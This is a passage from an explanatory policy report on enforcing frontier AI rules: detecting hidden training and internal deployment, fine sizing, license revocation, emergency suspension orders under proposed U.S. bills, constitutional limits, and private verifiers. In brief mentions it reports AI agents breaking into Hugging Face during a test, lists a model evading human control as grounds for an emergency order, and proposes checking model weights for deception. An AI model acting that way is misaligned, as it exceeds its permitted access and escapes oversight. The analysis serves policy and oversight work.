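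A developer could still avoid detection by using a different shell company with each compute provider. Rules that make companies disclose their real owners would expose some of these shell companies. Few customers need enough compute to train a frontier model, so officials could also investigate suspicious ones individually. If one provider is abroad, officials would need a foreign government's help.

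Distributed training, which spreads the work across several sites, could make detection harder too. Developers prefer one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Jules Robins also complained that the 2024 bill didn't address a recent Google paper suggesting that a developer could train a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place. Mowshowitz shared the worry but expected such training to remain inefficient and hard to scale for some time. Belfield concedes that his plan would make much less sense if distributed training improved significantly.

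Undeclared internal deployment is the hardest violation to find. Salvador's *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, such as use inside the company, first among its five challenges. In his scheme, the regulator authorizes and monitors training, so it knows that the model exists. But it may not know whether staff have started using the model before the regulator certifies it.

Monitoring compute wouldn't reveal much. Model B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, or two FLOP per parameter. If 5,000 employees each generated a million tokens a day, the company would use 4 × 10^21 FLOP a day, about a three-hundredth of the daily compute used in training. Officials would hardly notice that among a large company's other work. They would be more likely to notice if the company ran vast numbers of copies to automate its research, but the company could still disguise this as ordinary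 customer traffic.

Regulators would then have to rely on whistleblowers and company records. Salvador recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers, and a tip could lead officials to request the logs that show who used the model and for what. The law would also have to define when testing becomes deployment. Developers have to run a model to evaluate it, so without a definition, a company could call months of useful work a test.

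### Developers in other countries

Detection is easier because few companies can train frontier models. Belfield estimated in 2024 that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. He also noted that many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

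Data centers are less concentrated. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which was enough for a large training run in 2023. American technology companies owned most of them. Only a minority held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. The estimate is three years old, and Egan and Heim saw their scheme partly as a way to get a better one.

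An American regulator can't send inspectors to a data center in China, but it can supervise foreign developers that rent from American cloud companies. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. A cloud provider can monitor customers' use and cut off their access at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. Egan and Heim also warned that strict American rules could push customers toward countries with weaker ones, so they wanted the United States to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks.

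Belfield would use chips as leverage over governments too. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Serial numbers, a registry and random audits would help track where the chips went. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips," which is some evidence that this leverage exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter export controls, claims that China relies on the West for over 90% of its AI computing capacity.

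But smugglers still get chips past the controls. The same group cites an estimate that they diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. If those chips were as fast as H100s, that is about nine times as many as a developer would need to train Model B in 90 days. The group supports the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where AI chips are. Location checks could show that a chip had left the country it was sold to, but not what anyone was computing with it.

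A country that can make enough good chips itself would have little reason to accept Belfield's bargain. A developer there could also stay below the threshold, as DeepSeek has done, and regulators would have no violation to detect.

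## Fines, revocation and emergency powers

Officials who find a violation could tell the public, fine the developer, remove it from the register, ban the use of its model, revoke its license or bar it from the market. Prosecutors could charge the people responsible. In an emergency, the government might also want to suspend a model before proving that anyone broke a rule.

Anderljung and colleagues would start with publicity and fines, and keep licensing for the riskiest activities. Publicity and fines suit violations that a supervisor can correct, such as a missing safety test, but not irreversible ones, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. A government that relied on these milder sanctions would still need some way to act before an irreversible violation occurred.

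### Customers who must check the register

McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing their registry mainly by requiring companies that use a frontier model to verify that its developer has registered it. Developers that failed to register would also face government fines set as a percentage of their annual turnover.

Suppose Model B's developer skips registration and offers the model to 200 companies. Each company checks the register, doesn't find Model B and has to turn it down, so the developer loses sales before any official opens a case. Officials are also more likely to hear about the model. If each company independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

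But a small business may not know which model runs inside the accounting software it buys. The duty would be easier to enforce against cloud platforms and software companies, which deal with developers directly.

If officials removed a developer from the register, as the 2023 proposal allowed, every hospital, bank and school that relied on Model B would have to stop using it. Officials might hesitate to cause that much disruption over a bad filing, and a developer with many customers could count on that. The threat of removal would be more believable if officials could first bar the developer from taking new customers and give existing ones time to switch.

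### How large a fine must be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A fine deters it only if

F > G / p

where F is the fine, G is the gain from breaking the rule and p is the probability that the government catches and fines the company.

Suppose Model B's developer has a turnover of $10 billion a year and could gain $300 million by releasing the model 60 days before it gets its license. If officials had a 25% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion, or 12% of turnover, to make early release unprofitable on average.

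The fines in actual bills and laws are much lower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill from July 2026, would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current registration. Breaking the bill's reporting and audit rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies each amount to the early release of Model B, treated as one continuing violation. A prosecutor who counted several violations could ask for more.

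| Penalty | Fine after 60 days | Expected cost at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a day | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| $1 million a day | $60 million | $15 million |
| 3% of turnover | $300 million | $75 million |
| 12% of turnover | $1.2 billion | $300 million |

With any of the first three, the developer still expects to come out well ahead.

The bill's fine for not registering comes to $3.65 million a year and applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The U.S. attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply, which should worry it more than the fine. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports under the bill could sue too, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would block or pause theirs. State lawsuits would help if the federal government was reluctant to sue a company it favored.

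Excluding a model from the market reduces the fine needed to deter a violation. If officials can also make a developer they catch give up the whole $300 million, the fine has to exceed only G(1 − p)/p, which is $900 million. If the chance of detection also rises to 50%, the necessary fine falls to $300 million, exactly the EU's 3%. Better detection can therefore deter violations as well as a much larger fine, and it is less likely to ruin a company that made an honest mistake.

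A fine based on turnover has little effect on a company with no sales. The new laboratory in the earlier example spends $2 billion a year on research but has nothing to sell, so a fine of 3% of its turnover would be zero. The EU's alternative cap of €15 million is under 1% of that laboratory's yearly spending. A law could instead base fines on spending, which some proposals use to decide which developers to cover.

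Raising a fine above what a company can pay does not make it a stronger deterrent. The small firm that distilled a dangerous model has an income of $10 million. A fine of $100 million would bankrupt it, so a fine of $1.2 billion would deter it no more.

### Revoking licenses and prosecuting people

A company that loses its license loses future business, which can be worth more than any fine. The effect depends on what the license covers. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a developer that lost its deployment permit for a model would have to stop selling access but could keep the model on its servers. If it lost the permit for the weights, it would have no right to possess them. Revoking the weights permit would be the better sanction for a developer with poor security, because thieves could still steal a model left on its servers after sales stopped.

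Revoking a whole company's license is harsher and harder to reverse than revoking a permit for one model. In 2002 a conviction for obstructing justice effectively ended Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, because a convicted firm could not audit public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Perhaps five to ten American companies are at the frontier of AI, so a regulator would be reluctant to close one of them. Permits for individual models would let it revoke something without closing the company.

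By default, the Administrative Procedure Act already requires a federal agency to warn a license holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before revoking its license. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

The Center for AI Policy's bill would impose civil and criminal liability for breaking its rules or misusing AI, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The new agency would also have emergency powers to deal with imminent threats from AI. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, argued that the government had to be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency.

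The FRONTIER Act uses criminal penalties more narrowly. Most of its duties carry only civil fines, but anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An executive would serve a prison sentence personally, whereas shareholders can end up paying a company's fine. But prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was willful, and managers who fear prosecution may put less in writing.

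### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evading human control, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

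An order can cover development, internal use or release. It doesn't have to shut the model down completely; the secretary could bar certain users or allow use only with particular safeguards. The order must state what would end it and describe any changes that would make the model acceptable. Anthropic had no such statement when the government restricted its models in June 2026.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. Suppose the bill is in force and Commerce suspends Model B on March 1. The process could run like this:

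| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect |
| March 4 | Deadline for the secretary to notify Congress |
| March 5 | The developer asks for a hearing, six days before its deadline |
| April 4 | Deadline for the secretary's decision after the hearing |
| April 10 | The secretary issues a final order, and the developer can challenge it in court |
| July 9 | The final order expires unless the secretary renews it |

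The provisional order could last at most 45 days. Because the developer asked for a hearing, the order would expire a week after the secretary's decision if that came sooner. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which would prevent a chain of temporary orders that never reach a judge. But the secretary could renew the final order every 90 days indefinitely, with a new finding each time.

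At the hearing, the secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. Under licensing, the burden of proof is on the developer instead. The inconclusive trial of whether Model B helped novices might have been a reason to refuse the model a license, but it would be weak support for an emergency order.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have less freedom than the hearing officer. It could set aside a final order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in effect during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise.

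A developer that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day. If Model B brings in an extra $5 million a day, that fine should be enough to deter its developer, since officials already know about the model and will probably notice if it stays on sale. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from one model would take in about $55 million a day, so it might defy the order if money were the only penalty. The attorney general could also get a court order against the company without having to show, as is usually required, that fines would be inadequate.

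An order would also cover any version of the model that the developer fine-tuned and any new model it trained mainly on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, any successor that took over the model and anyone who knowingly helped violate the order. But a foreign competitor that had already copied the model and acted alone could keep using it.

### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, Commerce would need a judge of the same Washington court to suspend a model, even if it found an imminent risk, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the proposal still lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments," The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported.

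Anthropic's draft sets the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer kinds of danger. The list in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* includes biological weapons but not chemical ones, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas would qualify under the House bill but apparently not under the draft.

The word "imminent" could matter as much as the numbers. Suppose a developer plans to publish Model B's weights on Monday, and officials believe terrorists would need eight months to turn them into a weapon. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so Commerce could argue that the risk begins on Monday even if the deaths come later. Anthropic's version, according to press reports, requires a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing the harm, and a judge might decide that eight months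 is too distant to be imminent.

Going to court first can be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But Commerce would need to have its evidence ready, and a judge with no technical background would make the decision. The benefit is that an official with a grudge against a company would have to persuade someone outside the administration.

Both proposals would also restrict other parts of the government. Anthropic's draft would stop any other agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still limit a model for a different reason, such as preventing foreigners from using a sensitive technology. The June restrictions on Anthropic were based on export controls, so the bill might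 not have prevented them.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting this power after what happened to it in June. People who usually support its positions on safety strongly criticized its draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that blocking a model would be much harder under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought the draft was weaker, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done.

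The critics are right that the two approaches differ in speed and in which side has to make its case. These differences matter most in the first days of an emergency, when there is likely to be the least evidence. A law could combine the two approaches by letting Commerce suspend a model for a week and requiring a judge's approval for any longer suspension.

### Homeland Security's proposed shutdown power

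A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the department within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

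Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and can apply before an incident occurs, so it is better suited to such a case.

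### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals was law at the start of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23. Representative Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19 but had not published the text by November 29. She wants to let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

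Stanciuc reported that by October 20 Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite its clause on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." The changes it announced did not concern the judge's role.

Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But President Trump can still veto what they pass, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

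### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing beforehand, but courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to halt dangerous mining operations immediately, with a hearing for the owners afterward. The case is the best precedent for suspending a frontier model before holding a hearing.

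The hearing must come soon afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court let New York suspend a horse trainer's license without a prior hearing, but found the state's procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing after the suspension. The trainer could have served his whole 15-day suspension before anyone heard his case. In *Hodel*, by contrast, mine owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days.

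The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary 30 days to review an order. A developer that earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months could lose a large part of that income before the decision. The secretary would also be reviewing an order that the same office issued. The bill's other protections, especially access to the evidence, count in its favor, but a shorter deadline would make it more likely to survive a court challenge.

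Fines raise their own constitutional problems. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had failed to report that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country. The government tried to keep all of it, and the Supreme Court ruled that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. A court could rule the same way on a fine of 12% of turnover for late registration, though probably not on the same fine for hiding a dangerous model.

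In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil fines. An agency that fined AI developers in its own hearings could face a similar challenge. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring the attorney general to sue to collect fines.

### Delegation to an agency

Congress can't give an agency lawmaking power without guidance, but the statute only has to contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation under that test as recently as 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

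*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) sets a stricter limit by requiring clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. A general licensing system based on an old export law would be vulnerable to this objection. A new statute that plainly authorized licensing would avoid it, which is a reason to seek legislation from Congress.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill leaves more for the agency to decide than the FRONTIER Act does. The FRONTIER Act sets its own thresholds in dollars and compute, and the agency may only raise them. The 2024 bill largely leaves the agency to define the most dangerous class of models, and to decide most of the scoring for permits. Those provisions would be easier to attack, particularly because they could amount to a ban.

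Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a vague law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws themselves. If a developer argued that a new button was not a "substantial change" to Model B, a judge might not defer to the agency's view. Congress can reduce this uncertainty by expressly assigning the definition to the agency. The FRONTIER Act does so for substantial modifications and sets a 180-day deadline for the rules.

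### Whether licensing a model restrains speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed publication would endanger national security.

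Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects to nearly every such bill, and that he wanted critics who could distinguish a hopeless law from a doubtful one. He conceded that Cato's critiques often point to real issues. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't show whether Duffield was right.

The answer depends partly on whether a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption code were a prior restraint. Model weights are also a kind of code that researchers share and study, so this is the best precedent for Duffield's side. It is a weak precedent, though, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again.

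In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A license that depended on whether Model B could break into computers would fit this reasoning well, but one that depended on whether it explained how to grow a pathogen would be harder to defend, since an explanation is much closer to ordinary speech. Mark and Scher's more cautious view of the First Amendment is consistent with both cases.

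Even if models were speech, some forms of licensing could still be constitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court said that a censor must quickly approve a film or go to court and prove its case there, and may delay the film only briefly while a judge decides. Anthropic's draft comes close to this procedure. A licensing system that makes developers wait for approval and puts the burden of proof on them is nearly the opposite.

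The Court has also objected to permits that leave too much to an official's judgment. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it struck down parts of a permit system for newspaper racks because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason. The 2024 bill's points for reputation would be easy to challenge under that ruling. Mowshowitz thought the government could use them to deny a permit to Elon Musk, for example. Published, specific criteria would help answer this objection whether or not a court treated the model as speech.

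The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be hard to defend under *Freedman*, because the developer generally could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, which might take 45 days. The House bill exempts claims that the emergency power itself violates the Constitution. A developer could challenge the law immediately but might have to wait to argue that the government had used a valid law to suppress its particular model.

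## Who would grant licenses and inspect developers

An official who reviews a license application has to understand the evidence, and many of the people best able to understand it are employed by AI companies. To find reviewers, some proposals would create a new agency, some would add an office to an existing department, and some would have the government license private firms to do most of the examining.

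### A new agency

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has the most detailed plan for a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would choose its head, and the Senate would have to confirm them. According to Mowshowitz, the agency's senior officials could not own AI-related stock or have worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation."

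These rules would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly official with a job, but they would also keep out people with recent knowledge. An engineer who qualified for a senior post in December 2026 would have left her company by December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between government and industry, but also that the rules were too harsh. The agency could instead hire the engineer sooner and keep her away from her former employer's applications. But a handful of companies would file most of the applications, so she might have to be kept away from a large share of the work.

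The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay for many jobs, so a job with a base salary of $160,000 would pay $240,000. Federal pay tops out at about $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even median AI talent, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

Three people, called AI Judges in the bill, would decide each application, with technical help from private evaluators. The agency would pick each panel at random, so a company couldn't cultivate the officials hearing its case. A company that lost could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought these appeals protected against the wrong mistake. Appeals in criminal cases protect innocent people, he argued, but the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model, and the bill gives the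 company several chances to get approval. Jules Robins pointed to a partial remedy, a second official with legal standing to challenge an agency head who wasn't cautious enough.

At the projected rate of almost 230 applications a year, each taking 60 days, about 38 would be under review at any time. If a panel could handle five at once, the agency would need eight panels, or 24 judges, not counting the evaluators, the appeals board and the staff who monitor hardware.

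### An office in an existing department

Mowshowitz asked someone who knew how government worked to read the bill. That person's one big objection was to creating a new agency, because an existing one would already have managers, experts and enforcement staff. Mowshowitz thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop its own culture, but he left the question open.

The U.S. Congress has mostly considered offices inside the Department of Commerce. A 2024 bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. The FRONTIER Act would give most of its duties to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private reviewers.

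The bill creates the under secretary's position in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the secretary of commerce would appoint this under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill authorizes no budget or special hiring powers, and its fees would cover only the cost of registration. Yet the office, starting with no staff, would have 180 days to write its main rules.

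An earlier, more generous draft by the same sponsors, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the Commerce Department. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have authorized the center by statute and funded it. According to the LessWrong post, the draft would have provided $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overhead, $100 million would pay for 250 people.

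CAISI would benefit from the stability. It lacks statutory authorization and adequate funding, according to the America First Policy Institute, so an administration could reorganize it without asking Congress. Its leadership also changed quickly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department dropped its plan to appoint a researcher named Burns, most recently at Anthropic, and chose Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall was an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). The LessWrong post, written soon after lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, says Fall had already left, as had Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

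The department didn't say that it dropped Burns because of Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. But when a cabinet secretary can fire a center's director at will, the center has little protection if a technical finding is politically inconvenient. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would make the director more independent. An agency outside the department would be more independent still, although the president could usually fire its head.

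### Regulatory markets

Private reviewers could ease the shortage of government experts because they can pay market salaries. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed a system built on this advantage. Hadfield is the law scholar behind the 2023 registry proposal, and Clark works at Anthropic. They published a first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, in 2020.

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough, so nearly all have asked standards organizations outside government to write them. But many of those requirements involve value judgments, such as how to weigh risk against innovation, and voters can't hold an industry committee accountable for them.

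In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Suppose a government requires banks that use AI to approve no more than one fraudulent transaction in 10,000. A private regulator applies for a license by showing that its methods can meet that target. Each of these banks must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. One regulator might send inspectors, while another might write software that samples each bank's transactions. If the government's audit finds that the second regulator's banks approved three fraudulent transactions in 10,000, that regulator must improve or lose its license.

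This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the target and the bank can't opt out. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems, which they think governments are unlikely to build themselves. A private regulator could also get licenses in several countries and sell much the same service in each. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market in AI testing companies.

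The idea works well for bank fraud because fraud is common enough to count. Frontier models are a much harder case. Suppose a careless private regulator oversees five developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in three years is

0.99^15 ≈ 0.86

A careful regulator that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% would have a clean record about 98.5% of the time. After three years, the government would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which regulator was ten times as dangerous. Developers might prefer the careless regulator because it required less of them.

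Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets suit every problem. To judge how well private regulators prevent rare disasters, the government would have to look at their methods and at smaller failures, such as stolen model weights or safeguards that outside testers broke easily. That requires technical staff, so the government would still need some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

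### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adapts this idea for the largest developers. A company would need a licensed independent verification organization if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The requirement would apply to Model B's developer, which has $10 billion a year in revenue, if it spent more than about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, but not to the new laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing.

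The bill requires large developers to hire auditors each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could pass these audits by following it faithfully. Verifiers would instead judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

To get a license, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, the qualifications of its staff and how it would keep up with new models. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. Developers would then have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report.

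At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. Suppose it reports on March 1 that the safeguards on Model B are too weak. The developer has until March 15 to explain what it will do about them, and the verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. By March 31, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If the verifier thinks Model B poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours so the secretary can consider an emergency order.

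The verifier can't itself block Model B. The bill sets fines for developers that don't hire a verifier, deny it access or fail to respond to its findings. It sets no similar fine for a developer that responds honestly and then does little, although the under secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. The publicity might still matter a lot to a company whose customers include banks and hospitals.

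A verifier would lose its license if its plan was misleading, it departed seriously from the plan, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem, recommended a good enough fix and been ignored. That exception is fair to a verifier that gave a proper warning, but it also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

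Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising yet, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praised it for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods.

But the bill's public standard is vague. It treats a developer's protections as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a verifier values Model B's benefits at $20 billion a year and fears a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The model passes easily if the verifier puts the yearly chance of that disaster at 0.1%, for an expected loss of $1 billion, but fails at 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion. Nobody has good data for choosing between those probabilities. A private firm would therefore make much of the value judgment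 that Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make.

The system could also take a long time to start. Developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take a client, so the requirement would never begin if nobody qualified for a license. If the under secretary met the 180-day deadline for writing rules and licensed such a verifier six months later, the requirement would begin about two years after the bill became law.

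California legislators have considered a voluntary version. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require the largest developers to hire a verifier.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Credit ratings worked the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. The bill bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the annual compliance audit. Its section on verifiers has no such ban, but it requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make verifiers disclose their funding.

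Even a fixed fee can create pressure when a verifier has so few customers. If three firms verified five developers, a firm with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its verification income when one left. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one. The government could reduce the pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund, though developers would then have less chance to reward a verifier for better methods.

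Having few verifiers would also make it hard to revoke a verifier's license. If one of three firms lost its license, the other two might not have enough staff to take on its clients. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

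Lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers careful, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might enter the business, since a firm with $50 million in revenue couldn't pay for a $1 billion disaster and insurers might refuse to cover it. But with the protection, the main threat to a verifier that does poor work would be losing its license.

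Public agencies can also depend on the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the legal power to refuse certification, but it relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the plane. An AI agency would be in a similar position if it depended on developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic to explain their own test results.

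Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would have a regulator set the standards and the government itself, rather than private verifiers, check that companies meet them. That would remove the commercial pressure on verifiers, but the government would need enough skilled staff to do the checking.

### Dividing the work between public and private reviewers

A government could use public reviewers for some work and private reviewers for the rest. *Public vs Private Bodies (2024)*, led by Merlin Stein, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including nuclear safety and life sciences. It concludes that the case for public reviewers is stronger when the activity is more dangerous, the information is more sensitive, and a company's claims are more costly to verify.

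Public bodies should take part directly in AI tests that are critical to safety, especially those that require access to the inside of a model. In a black-box test, the evaluator only sends prompts and reads the answers. White-box testing gives full access, including to the weights, and gray-box testing gives partial access. Private firms could do much of the remaining work under public oversight.

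Applied to Model B, the division might look like this:

| Task | Who would do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model to see how much it could help with a pathogen | Public body | The danger is high and the results are sensitive |
| Examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception | Public body | The evaluator needs the weights |
| Send thousands of ordinary prompts to test its refusals | Private firm | Many firms could do it, and others can repeat it cheaply |
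| Check who can enter the data center | Private firm | Security auditors already do this in other industries |

Public bodies would still do a large share of this work. *Public vs Private Bodies* suggests that a big jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety, and that the number should grow with the risk and with the industry's size and concentration. The agency would also need extensive access to models and facilities.

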